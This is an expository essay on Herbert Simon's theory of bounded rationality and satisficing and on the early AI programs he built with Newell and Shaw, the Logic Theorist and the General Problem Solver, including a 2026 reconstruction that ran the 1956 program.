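# Hunter Crowther-Heyck's account of Newell and Simon's early artificial intelligence program

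## Heyck's biography and Simon's theory of decisions before the computer

Hunter Heyck, a historian of science at the University of Oklahoma, wrote a biography of Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the American social scientist who, with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, wrote some of the first programs in artificial intelligence. Their Logic Theorist of 1955–56 searched for proofs in elementary logic. Simon had studied how officials and managers make decisions for about twenty years before he took up the computer, and Heyck treats the programs as a continuation of that work. Heyck received his doctorate from Johns Hopkins in 2000. According to his university staff profile, he studies the tools people have used to model the mind and society. A second book, *Age of System* (2015), covers modern social science more widely.

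The biography, *Herbert A. Simon: The Bounds of Reason in Modern America* (2005), appeared under the name Hunter Crowther-Heyck. It grew out of Heyck's thesis, "Herbert Simon, Organization Man", whose title hints at the book's argument. References take up 71 of its 420 pages. Gibbens (2007), who reviewed it for a course on information labor, says it tells Simon's life through ideas and institutions up to the late 1960s, and adds that other reviewers were friendly but wanted more about the private man and a plainer verdict on his science. Heyck acknowledged that he had at first sided with Simon's economics but disliked his psychology and political science, and that he came round partly because of Simon's political beliefs. Simon had told his own story in *Models of My Life* (1991). Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, calls that autobiography highly crafted and thinks it plays down parts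 of Simon's career. This matters because much of the story of the 1930s comes from Simon's later recollections.

Simon grew up in Milwaukee, the son of an electrical engineer, and discovered the social sciences through the books of an uncle who had studied economics. In *Herbert Simon*, a short autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, he recalled entering the University of Chicago in 1933 with the idea that social science needed the rigor and mathematics of physics. He took his degrees in political science, then ran a research group at Berkeley, taught at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and sat in on the seminars of the Cowles Commission, a center of mathematical economics. In 1949 he moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh to help start a business school. He shared the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, with Newell in 1975, and won the Nobel prize in economics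 in 1978.

### Choice and control at Chicago

Heyck divides the social sciences that Simon knew into sciences of choice and sciences of control. The sciences of choice, chiefly economics, explain what people do by their individual choices. The sciences of control, such as sociology and social psychology, explain it by the influence of other people and institutions. If asked why a clerk stamps forms all day, an economist would say that the clerk prefers the job, at its wage, to the others on offer, while a sociologist would talk about training, habit and the supervisor. Each explanation omits most of what the other covers. According to the book distributor Woodslane's description of the biography, Simon joined the two in a new field, systems science.

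Simon could study both control and choice at the University of Chicago in the 1930s, and Heyck devotes two chapters to the university in that period. By Gibbens's account, the first covers the political scientists around Charles Merriam and their interest in control, which for them meant enlightened public administration under an elected government. The second covers mathematics and logic. Gibbens classes these under control too, but they seem to fit better with choice, since Simon learned his mathematical economics from Henry Schultz, whom he called his most important mentor, and his logic from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

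Spender would add Frank Knight, whom Heyck did not count, to the list of influences on Simon. Knight was the leading figure in Chicago's economics department when Simon arrived, and was famous for separating risk, where one can put probabilities on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where one can't. Spender thinks Knight's influence was formative but "backhanded", meaning that Simon worked out much of his position in reaction to Knight's, perhaps without noticing.

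The evidence for this is thin, and Spender calls the argument speculative. Simon read Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* for his doctorate and cited it in four cursory footnotes. Spender finds no sign that the two men had any dealings, and Knight does not appear in Simon's autobiography. Spender's strongest evidence concerns Charner Perry, a philosopher on the doctoral committee whom Simon remembered as its sharpest critic. Perry edited a journal in which Knight published regularly, and Knight had written in 1939 that nobody can stick consistently to a sharp line between facts and values, which is the line Simon's thesis drew. Knight may well have influenced some of the objections Simon had to answer, but that would not make him a source of the theory, and on the documents Heyck's omission looks reasonable.

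### Playgrounds and premises

Simon's theory of decisions began with a field study he did as a student in 1934–35 of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the heads of the two agencies agreed about the program's aims and did not seem to be fighting over jurisdiction. Yet they quarrelled constantly about how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and paying adults to supervise the play.

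According to Simon's economics books, the two officials should have moved money between upkeep and supervision until the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. Simon concluded that they did not do this because they couldn't. Nobody could measure how much recreation a dollar of either produced, and the officials' rough ideas of it clashed. One saw a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

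Simon later called this subgoal identification. When people cannot connect a large goal with anything they can do, they judge their decisions by a smaller goal that they can act on. Their experience and department largely determine which smaller goal they use. In 1958 he and DeWitt Dearborn found the same pattern among businessmen who had all read the same description of a company. The sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, and the manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. Spender concludes instead from the Milwaukee case that choices of value determine what the facts mean. Simon stresses what the officials could know and compute, but he gave this account more than forty years afterwards, when he had long been working as a psychologist.

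Simon wrote his dissertation on administrative decisions in his spare time at Berkeley and published a revised version as *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who had written about how managers decide, influenced the book considerably and sent Simon detailed comments on a draft. Simon criticized the standard advice on good administration, which he compared to proverbs because it came in contradictory pairs. For example, managers were told to give each supervisor few subordinates, but also to keep the number of levels in the hierarchy low. If an organization has 625 workers and every supervisor has five subordinates, it needs four levels of supervisors (125, 25, 5 and 1). With 25 subordinates each, it needs only two. A manager who follows one piece of advice has to go against the other, and the proverbs give no basis for choosing between them.

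Simon proposed to study decisions instead, and to break them down into their premises. A decision premise is a fact or value that a person takes as given when deciding. Two people with the same skills, knowledge, values and aims will make the same decision if both reason properly. In Simon's view, a theory of administration should therefore focus mainly on where people's premises come from, and less on who reasons better.

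Suppose a city engineer has to pick one playground to resurface this year. The council has set the budget and told the department to put safety first. The accounts office supplies the price per square yard, and the engineer knows from years of training what a dangerous surface looks like. The engineer still makes the choice, but bases it on premises that mostly came from other people. Both of Heyck's families are present here, since other people control the premises and the engineer does the choosing.

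Simon listed authority, loyalty to the group, the criterion of efficiency, information and training as ways an organization supplies premises for its members' decisions. He used "authority" in a mild sense, to mean that an employee accepts the employer's choices within a certain zone. A secretary, for example, agrees to type letters without knowing in advance which ones.

It is a little uncertain how central the premise was in 1947. Simon already defined communication as the passing of premises from one member of an organization to another. But his sentence calling the premise the smallest unit of analysis comes from the introduction he added in 1957, and the political scientist Edward Banfield, reviewing that edition, pointed out that the word was in neither edition's index. The book drew little attention at first. Heyck, whom Spender quotes, wrote that "its acceptance was due as much to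 its critics" as to its admirers. One of these critics, Dwight Waldo, objected in 1952 that Simon had built a science of administration around efficiency when the field was turning away from it in the name of democracy. Simon replied that political theorists reasoned too loosely to pass an elementary course in logic.

### Choosing without maximizing

*Administrative Behavior* was clearer about what people cannot do than about what they do instead. People do not know all the alternatives, are unsure about outside events, and cannot calculate all the consequences. Simon later admitted that this made the limits of reason a leftover category, covering whatever falls short of omniscience. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he tried to describe how people actually choose. Simon's (1953) draft for the RAND Corporation, under the same title, already offers a model for "organisms"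 with limited computing ability.

In the classical theory, a person gives every possible outcome *s* a value *V*(*s*), works out the possible outcomes of each alternative and their probabilities, and chooses the alternative with the highest expected value. Simon let *V*(*s*) be either 1, for satisfactory, or 0, for unsatisfactory. The person picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie within that set. If alternatives come up one at a time, the person takes the first that meets this condition.

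His example is the sale of a house, with $15,000 as the acceptable price. Suppose the seller receives one offer a day for three days and must sell on the third. Each day the offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $20,000. The satisficing seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000 and, if none comes in the first two days, takes the third day's offer.

A maximizing seller has to work backwards from the end. The offer on day three is worth $15,500 on average, so on day two the seller accepts only an offer above $15,500. Half of the possible offers exceed that, and they average $18,000. Waiting for day two is therefore worth ½ × $18,000 + ½ × $15,500 = $16,750, and the only day-one offer that beats this is $20,000. The plan brings in ¼ × $20,000 + ¾ × $16,750 = $17,562.50 on average.

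The satisficing seller, who also takes $16,000 on day one, averages ½ × $18,000 + ½ × $16,750 = $17,375, which is $187.50, or about one percent, less than the maximizer. In a single sale, either may come out ahead. If the offers are $16,000 and then $20,000, the maximizer gains $4,000 by waiting. If they are $16,000, $14,000 and $12,000, the maximizer waits and ends up with $12,000.

To gain that one percent, the maximizer needs to know the chances of every offer on every later day. In an appendix, Simon derived the general rule for such a seller and remarked that it takes "virtually complete information" about future offers, which real sellers seldom have.

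The satisficer does well in this example because $15,000 happens to be a sensible level. Someone who held out for $21,000 would refuse every offer for two days and average $15,500. So a lot depends on how the level is set. Simon drew on psychologists' work on aspiration levels, which held that people raise their standard when good alternatives are easy to find and lower it when they are not. His house seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price without calculating any probabilities.

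An economist might say that this is still maximizing, with the cost of searching included. George Stigler built a theory of search on that basis in 1961. Simon granted that the two might be equivalent in the long run, if standards keep adjusting. But he objected that a seller who maximizes this way must estimate the costs and returns of further searching, which is the same kind of calculation that was too hard in the first place. That seems right about how people choose, though an economist could still say that the results look much the same.

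Simon developed his theory before he introduced the terms now associated with it. Spender says Simon introduced "satisficing" in a 1956 paper, and Competition Policy International dates "bounded rationality" to his 1957 collection *Models of Man*. Banfield thought that satisficing undermined the 1947 book, which had told administrators to get the largest result from given resources, and he preferred the earlier version. Simon answered that satisficing had been implicit all along. Banfield's objection was reasonable, at least as it applied to the book's advice to administrators.

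### What an organization does for a limited mind

In 1955 Simon argued, against both economists and administrative theorists, that organizations would hardly need an internal structure if everyone were omniscient. Each member would see the best action for the whole, so departments, reports and instructions would have no purpose. Their assumption of complete rationality therefore eliminated most of what they wanted to explain about the inside of a firm.

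People with limited knowledge and attention need a hierarchy because it divides a problem that nobody can hold in mind into parts that specialists can handle. It gives each specialist a goal they can observe and measure, and it passes their conclusions on to the people who need them as premises. In 1978 Simon called organizations "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". The city engineer can think properly about surfaces because the council has already dealt with the budget. But the same division of work narrows what the engineer is likely to notice. Milwaukee's two officials were at odds because each had a goal clear enough to work with and a department organized around it.

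Simon may have been too hopeful about organizations. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes him as surprisingly positive about how they collect information and reach decisions, and cites the failures of Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the Federal Emergency Management Agency as counterexamples. Simon's theory can explain such failures, since bad premises travel down a hierarchy as easily as good ones, but he spent more effort on explaining how organizations manage to reason at all.

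The 1955 model had a more technical gap, which was that it specified when a search should stop but not which alternatives to examine first. In a house sale, the buyers determine the order in which offers arrive, but a chess player has to find the alternatives. Simon tried his procedure on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but by looking only for a clearly winning position, he needed to examine fewer than 100. He could not say in what order a player would examine the moves, because no theory predicted it.

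## RAND, Carnegie Tech and the Logic Theorist, 1952 to 1956

Simon met Allen Newell and Shaw through the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. The two would help him turn searches like the one he had tried in chess into programs. In 1952 RAND's Systems Research Laboratory opened a full-size copy of an air-defense radar station to study how a crew makes decisions together, and Simon joined as a consultant. Newell, then 24, was one of the four researchers who had thought of building it.

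In the first experiment, 28 college students ran the station from February 4 to June 8, 1952, according to documents of the System Development Corporation (SDC), a company that RAND later spun off. The crew watched simulated radar, spoke to one another by telephone and decided when to send up planes, while the laboratory recorded their calls. The students did so well that Air Defense Command supplied a military crew for a second experiment in early 1953. Robert Chapman and colleagues (1959), in *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, concluded that such a system performs well only if its managers let the crew learn and adapt, as an organism does. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical conference paper, points out that the psychologists constantly had to intervene in the simulation they were observing.

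Newell came to the study of organizations from physics and mathematics. He wrote two reports at RAND that modeled organizations using axioms, then spent six weeks at the Munitions Board in Washington and concluded that such models were far from reality. In his memoir *Allen Newell*, Simon (1997) recalled that within minutes of meeting, he and Newell agreed that one could understand decisions in organizations by studying how people handle information. They also shared an interest in heuristics, or rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a solution. Newell had taken courses at Stanford from George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* had popularized the subject.

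J. C. Shaw, an actuary who had become a systems programmer, joined them because the radar station needed images for its screens. RAND had no equipment for simulating moving blips, so Newell and Shaw used a card-programmed calculator, a forerunner of the stored-program computer, to calculate the planes' positions and print them as maps. Newell and Shaw, and then Simon, learned from this work that a machine built for arithmetic could also arrange symbols that stood for airplanes.

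Few social scientists saw computers this way, even some years later. According to Heyck's *Simulating Cognition*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, social scientists who used computers at all in the late 1950s mostly used them for counting and repeated calculation. To simulate thinking, they first had to see the computer as a machine that processes symbols by logical rules. RAND was an unusually good place to learn this, since by some estimates RAND and SDC then employed about one in eight of the world's programmers. According to the abstract of Heyck's *Defining the Computer* (2008), Simon came to regard the computer, the organization and the individual mind as "species of the genus information processor".

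### From chess to geometry to logic

Simon learned to program the IBM 701, IBM's first stored-program computer, in the summer of 1954, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. That summer, while driving to watch some Air Force exercises, he and Newell talked at length about simulating human problem solving. Neither gave up organizational research at that point.

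Newell changed his mind after hearing a talk at RAND by Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, about a running program that learned to recognize letters and other patterns. Newell later called this his "conversion experience" because it convinced him that people could build far more complex adaptive systems. Simon's memoir dates the talk to September 1954, but *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) dates it to a Friday afternoon in mid-November. Both dates fall after the summer's conversation and Simon's programming lessons.

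Newell began with a design for a chess program, which he presented in March 1955. The program was to set itself subgoals, stop searching when it reached a set level of aspiration, and accept moves that were good enough, so it had much in common with the model of choice Simon published that year. Walter Pitts, who commented on the session, said that the other speakers were imitating the nervous system, while Newell was imitating "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". Newell never got the design running. He, Simon and Shaw worked out a language for chess that summer, but the computers of the time had too little memory.

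By then Newell had moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon and take a doctorate in industrial administration at Carnegie Tech. RAND kept him on its payroll as a one-man outpost. Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with the computer, and the three worked together by telephone, teletype and travel.

In October 1955 they turned from chess to geometry, and soon afterwards to logic. A geometry program would have had to deal with diagrams, and therefore with visual perception, while a logic program needed only strings of symbols. Laird and Rosenbloom add the practical reason that Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise deriving mathematics from logic. Logic had no special connection to the theory of decisions. Simon said that finding a proof is a selective search like any other discovery, and that having logic as its subject does not make the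 search more "logical".

### How the Logic Theorist finds a proof

In *Principia*, letters such as p and q stand for statements. The formula ~p means that p is false, p ∨ q means that at least one of the two is true, and p ⊃ q means that p implies q. The book marks its axioms and theorems with starred numbers. Definition *1.01 makes p ⊃ q another way of writing ~p ∨ q. The Logic Theorist (LT) starts from this definition and five axioms, and has to find a proof of a theorem that its user supplies.

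LT works backwards from the theorem. It begins with substitution, which means looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that becomes the wanted formula once other expressions replace its variables. Theorem *2.01, which is (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p, needs nothing more than this:

- Axiom *1.2 is (p ∨ p) ⊃ p.
- Putting ~p for p gives (~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ ~p.
- By definition *1.01, ~p ∨ ~p is the same as p ⊃ ~p, so the formula becomes (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p.

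If substitution fails, LT can try detachment. To prove a formula B, it looks for an axiom or theorem of the form A ⊃ B and then tries to prove A. If A does not follow by substitution, LT treats it as a subproblem and applies its methods to it.

LT can prove theorem *2.55, ~p ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q), with one detachment. It can use theorem *2.53, (p ∨ q) ⊃ (~p ⊃ q), replacing q throughout with (p ∨ q) ⊃ q. The right-hand side then becomes the formula to be proved, and the left-hand side becomes p ∨ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q), which LT now has to prove. This is theorem *2.25, which comes earlier in the book, so the search is over. A reader would write out the finished proof in the opposite order, starting with *2.25 and using *2.53 to derive *2.55.

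LT's remaining method is chaining, which links two implications through a middle term. To prove A ⊃ C, it looks for a known A ⊃ B and tries to prove B ⊃ C, or it looks for a known B ⊃ C and tries to prove A ⊃ B. For example, *2.07 is p ⊃ (p ∨ p) and axiom *1.2 is (p ∨ p) ⊃ p. Together they give p ⊃ p, which is *2.08.

Every subproblem can produce more subproblems, so LT needs a rule for when to stop. The 1956 program counts how often it has tried to prove a subproblem by substitution, and it takes on no new subproblems once the count passes 50. It also stops at the first proof it finds, much as Simon's satisficing house seller takes the first acceptable offer.

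This is heuristic search, in which a program explores only the steps that look promising according to its heuristics. LT ignores nearly everything that follows from the axioms and examines only formulas that could lead to the theorem it has to prove. It can therefore miss proofs. Newell, Shaw and Simon recognized, for instance, that LT's methods could never reach *2.13, p ∨ ~~~p, which *Principia* proves. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe LT as comparing its present state with the goal and choosing steps that reduce the difference, but this is means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon worked out only in 1957.

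The obvious alternative was to generate every possible proof. A program would start with the axioms, make every permitted substitution, replacement and detachment, and repeat this with all the results until it produced the theorem. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957) called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the museum's books. They guessed that it might have to generate a hundred million proofs to cover the second chapter of *Principia*, and thought this would take hundreds of thousands of years.

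The comparison makes LT look a little better than it was, because generating everything is about the worst systematic method. Logicians could already use a truth table, a quick mechanical test that checks every combination of true and false, to tell whether a formula of this kind is valid. A formula with three letters has only eight combinations. A truth table doesn't give a proof from the axioms, but it made the theorems easy to verify. The task was useful to Newell, Shaw and Simon mainly because finding the proofs required a search, and they wanted to study how a search can succeed without covering everything.

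### By hand and on the JOHNNIAC

Before LT ran on a computer, Simon simulated it by hand on December 15, 1955, and showed that the scheme could work. In January 1956 he gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program on it. They did the computer's work by each carrying out the instructions on their card when their turn came. By then Simon had told a class that "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine". Edward Feigenbaum, a student in the class, remembered that everyone looked blank.

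Newell and Simon published the design that summer. In the abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), they said they were concerned with specifying the system rather than realizing it in a computer. They wrote the design in a code they called the Logic Language, for an imaginary machine.

To run LT on the JOHNNIAC, RAND's own computer, Newell, Shaw and Simon needed a language that a real machine could execute. Programmers at the time usually wrote in machine code or something close to it, and reserved a fixed block of memory for each set of data. This suited arithmetic, but LT's formulas grew and shrank as it made substitutions, and nobody could predict how many subproblems it would create. The three men therefore developed the Information Processing Languages, or IPLs, which store data as lists. Each item in a list comes with the address of the next one, so a program can insert or remove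 an item by changing an address, without moving the others.

The team later renamed the Logic Language IPL-I, and IPL-II was the first version to run on a computer. They soon abandoned IPL-III because it took up too much of the JOHNNIAC's memory. IPL-V, which first ran in early 1958, became the public version. It came to run on many different machines, which was useful because, according to Heyck's essay, programmers in the late 1950s still had to write each program for one individual computer. John McCarthy credited IPL-II with prompting the list processing in Lisp, which he began in 1958 and which soon replaced the IPLs in artificial intelligence.

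LT produced its first proof on the JOHNNIAC, of theorem *2.01, on August 9, 1956. Newell and Simon brought a detailed specification, the results of simulating it by hand, and a program that was not yet fully running on any machine to that summer's workshop at Dartmouth College, for which McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence". Popular accounts often say mistakenly that the program was already working. Shrager says in the introduction to *Executable Archaeology* (March 2026) that they brought "a system that actually ran", but says a page later that no machine was running it yet.

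In the experiments that Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1957, LT proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For each theorem they let it use all the earlier ones, including any it had failed to prove. LT also found a proof of *2.85 that was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him. This proof was not one of the 38, since the 52 theorems end at *2.64, though histories usually mention them together. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper on the new proof that listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author.

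### Running the 1956 program seventy years later

Nobody seems to have run the published 1956 program on a machine before Moews and Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (November 2026). Moews copied out its roughly 300 instructions and wrote an interpreter for the imaginary machine it was written for. The program did not work as printed. Some operations were undefined, and the substitution routine looped endlessly when it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable. Moews also had to rewrite parts of the chaining method. A person working from a card would probably have noticed the loop and carried on sensibly, which may be why the hand simulations did not expose it.

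After these repairs, the 1956 program proves 40 of the 52 theorems. Moews and Shrager also ran an IPL-V version that Stefferud published for teaching in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963). It proves 33, plus a doubtful case, *2.2, where one step works only if the reader picks a suitable expression for a leftover variable. Its chaining code also contains an error, so some of its proofs can be invalid. The faulty rule happens to give a correct result for *2.13, a theorem that Newell, Shaw and Simon had said was out of LT's reach. In his March paper, Shrager had reported 16 proofs out of 23 for the same program and called this consistent with the original's behavior, although *2.13 was among the 16.

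These results make the famous figure of 38 more believable, but they don't reproduce it, because it came from the JOHNNIAC version and Moews and Shrager ran the programs from before and after that one. The JOHNNIAC version proved *2.17, which the repaired program cannot, so the 40 does not mean that the earlier program was slightly better. Newell, Shaw and Simon do not seem to have stated the time and memory limits they used in 1957, so nobody can match the conditions exactly.

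Moews and Shrager's results do count against Newell and Simon's claim in May 1956 that, judging from their hand simulations, LT would prove the theorems of the second chapter. The repaired program fails on 12 of the first 52, at least with its limit of 50 attempts. LT could find proofs both by hand and on a machine, but the hand simulations led Newell and Simon to expect too many.

The 1956 program also has no way to print a proof. It can find the steps and report that a proof exists, but Moews had to add instructions for printing the steps and write a separate program to put them together. Moews and Shrager take this as a sign of what Newell and Simon thought important enough to formalize in 1956. Newell and Simon had specified the search in detail but left out the proof that a mathematician would want to read. People simulating the program by hand would have had little need for a printed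 proof, since they could see each step as they made it.

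## The General Problem Solver and the new psychology, 1957 to 1976

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began a second program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They had drawn the Logic Theorist's heuristics largely from introspection and fitted them to logic alone. For GPS, they asked college sophomores to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and tried to write a program that approached the problems as the students did. They also wanted it to handle more than logic. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (1959) explains that GPS is called general because its methods are separate from the facts it needs about a particular subject.

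To use GPS, someone has to describe the subject in terms of objects and operators. An operator changes one object into another, as a saw changes logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in logic the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them.

### Differences and subgoals

GPS works mainly by means-ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal and chooses an operation that reduces the difference. Newell and his colleagues illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent looks for a telephone.

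GPS has three types of goal for this:

- **Transform** object *a* into object *b*. GPS compares the two and, if it finds a difference, sets the goal of reducing it. It then sets the goal of transforming the result into *b*.
- **Reduce** a difference between *a* and *b*. GPS looks for an operator that affects this kind of difference and sets the goal of applying it.
- **Apply** an operator to *a*. GPS checks whether *a* has the form that the operator requires. If it doesn't, GPS tries to transform *a* into that form.

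Applying an operator may thus require another transformation, with differences of its own, so GPS can go through the same cycle many levels down.

GPS finds its operators in a table of connections. In the version for logic, the rows are six kinds of difference, such as a missing variable, a different connective or two parts in the wrong order. The columns are twelve rules for rewriting formulas, and a mark in a cell means the rule can change that difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon filled in the table themselves, though they thought a program could easily work it out by comparing the two sides of each rule. They also ranked the differences, so GPS deals with differences between whole formulas before differences between their parts, and with missing variables before wrong order.

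Suppose GPS has to turn R·(~P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where the dot means that both statements are true. It gets there in three steps:

| Present formula | Difference from the goal | Rule that GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R·(~P ⊃ Q) | R is on the left instead of the right | Swap the two sides of the dot |
| (~P ⊃ Q)·R | The left part has ⊃ instead of ∨ | Rewrite A ⊃ B as ~A ∨ B |
| (P ∨ Q)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of ∨ |
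| (Q ∨ P)·R | None | |

GPS sets up 16 goals to find these steps, and some of the goals lead nowhere. To get rid of the ⊃, it first tries a rule that turns A ∨ B into ~(~A·~B). This rule doesn't apply to a formula with ⊃, so GPS would first have to change the connective, which was the purpose of using the rule. GPS rejects this new subgoal because it is no easier than the one it came from. It then tries the rule that rewrites A ⊃ B as ~A ∨ B. With ~P for A and Q for B, this gives ~~P ∨ Q, and the two negations cancel.

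Simon had watched two playground officials in Milwaukee replace a goal they couldn't measure with smaller ones they could act on. GPS also replaces a hard goal with easier ones, but after each subgoal it compares the result with the original goal again, which the officials couldn't do.

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method. GPS leaves out some detail, solves the simpler problem and uses that solution as a plan for the full problem. In one example, it has to turn (R ⊃ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q·P). GPS ignores the connectives, the negations and the order of the letters, which reduces the task to getting from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). It can do this by taking each half separately and joining them through R.

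Back in the full problem, GPS rewrites ~R ⊃ Q as ~Q ⊃ R and chains it with R ⊃ ~P to get ~Q ⊃ ~P. Two more rewritings produce the goal. The first plan GPS tried had failed when it put the details back, and Newell and his colleagues acknowledged that the time lost on such plans has to be counted.

### What GPS could not do

The same methods worked in trigonometry, where GPS needed 33 goals to show that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. But Newell, Shaw and Simon first had to supply new objects, operators and differences. GPS had no way to choose how to describe a problem, and it could not start unless someone gave it a test for whether it had reached the goal.

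GPS also contained very little knowledge about any subject. A student of trigonometry soon learns to reduce everything to sines and cosines, while GPS did so only in a roundabout way. Chess players care about features such as control of the center, and GPS would have needed another type of goal to handle these. Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped it might manage everyday common sense, but their evidence was the nursery school story, which they had told in English and not given to the program.

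Simon tried the method on programming in 1961, with a program he called the Heuristic Compiler. It compared a routine with a description of what the routine should do, and applied operators to reduce the difference. Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026), in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, ran a listing from Simon's papers and reproduced his published examples. One example worked only after they removed one of the routine's two descriptions, because the program always tried that description first and stopped when it failed. The program had only two operators for describing changes in the computer's memory, "load" and "replace". Simon said at the time that he was not offering a practical compiler, and in 1984 he called systems built this way "almost toy systems".

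GPS was also incomplete as psychology. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepted means-ends analysis as a general description of how human thinking is organized, but argued that it could not by itself explain why people's performance varies and why they improve with practice. Newell spent much of his later career on such gaps. According to Simon's memoir, he increasingly worked on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of the early programs, which led to the Soar system.

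### A program as a theory of thinking

Newell, Shaw and Simon had meanwhile made their case to psychologists in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, published in the *Psychological Review* in 1958. They described a problem solver as a set of memories containing symbols, elementary operations on those symbols, and rules for combining the operations into programs. In this information-processing psychology, a psychologist would explain a piece of behavior by writing a program that produces it.

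They insisted that they were not comparing relays with nerve cells. They held that a program describes behavior the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and that people could have written such programs even if computers had never existed. They used the computer to work out what the theory predicts. In his SSRC essay, Heyck quotes Newell and Simon as writing "the program is the theory", and says this made little sense to anyone without experience of computers as modeling tools. The 1958 paper he cites for the phrase does not seem to contain it, but the phrase is a fair summary of their position.

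A program can predict which problems someone will solve, in what order they will try things, and how long each problem will take relative to the others. Newell, Shaw and Simon did not test such predictions in 1958, because they had not fitted the Logic Theorist to human data and the data on human problem solving were too general for a detailed comparison. They looked for broad similarities instead.

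The program's success depended on which theorems it had in memory. It proved theorem *2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems, but failed when it had only the axioms. When they gave it theorem *2.03 as a hint, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. They said one could easily get the same results with people, but reported no experiment that did so.

People and the Logic Theorist also both showed what psychologists call set, a readiness to approach a problem in a particular way. The Logic Theorist needed about 45 minutes to prove *2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because they led it to try many approaches that failed, but only about 15 minutes when it had the axioms and one useful theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon pointed out that they had not designed this effect and could hardly have avoided it, since a search has to try some things before others. But if nearly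 any orderly search shows set, then finding it in both people and the Logic Theorist is weaker evidence than they suggested, because it does not show that the two search in the same way.

Their main argument for the theory was that the program could prove theorems. They knew the standard objection, that two systems may do the same thing by different processes. They replied that nobody else had specified a set of processes that could do the job, apart from exhaustive search, which was far too slow. This was a good reason to take the theory seriously, and it answered psychologists who thought problem solving too mysterious to be mechanical. But the program shows a way a person could find a proof, and psychologists also want to know how people actually find them.

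The thinking-aloud experiments were supposed to help with this. Students said what they were trying to do at each step, GPS printed a record of its goals, and the researchers compared the two. Newell and his colleagues treated what the students said as behavior to be explained, not as the students' own theory of thinking. Their 1959 paper on GPS doesn't report how many students there were or how closely GPS matched them. The comparison Newell and Simon published in 1961 used one student and one problem, the same one used above to illustrate planning. GPS and the student pursued many of the same subgoals, but the student could change both halves of the formula at once, while GPS had to change them one at a time.

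Matching a program's steps to a student's is a stricter test than comparing final answers, because a program that reaches the right formula by an odd route will fail. But the test covers only the steps that the student mentions, and different programs could produce the same steps. Newell, Shaw and Simon had also designed GPS to describe students like this one. Researchers who revise a program until it fits someone's record have described that record, and they need new people or new problems to find out whether the program predicts anything. One student is enough to show that the method can work, but not that people in general think this way.

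### Persuading the psychologists

Newell and Simon began recruiting before they had the results. In the summer of 1958 they ran a three-week seminar at RAND on simulating thought, sponsored by the Social Science Research Council. Twenty social scientists attended, and the seven staff included the psychologist George Miller and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. The attendees learned to program in IPL-IV and studied programs that simulated thinking.

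Heyck compared what the participants published before and after. About half carried on much as before, while nearly half, counting the staff, changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, who had worked on the statistics of measurement, was soon simulating belief systems and presidential elections. Miller wrote *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) with Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, and many psychologists took the book as a model for the new field. It was so close to Newell and Simon's ideas that, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Newell and Simon accused Miller and his co-authors of stealing their ideas and getting them wrong. The published version cites Newell and Simon's work throughout.

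Heyck admits that some participants would probably have moved in this direction anyway, since they were interested enough to apply, but he is less cautious about the seminar's wider effect. He sampled leading journals in five social sciences and found that about 25 percent of their articles used modeling in 1960, up from perhaps one percent before 1950. He credits the seminar with part of this increase. It seems unlikely that three weeks with twenty people contributed much to it. The seminar was aimed chiefly at psychology, yet only 18 percent of articles in the *Psychological Review* used modeling in 1960, compared with 48 percent in the *American Political Science Review*. The participants' own careers are better evidence of the seminar's effect.

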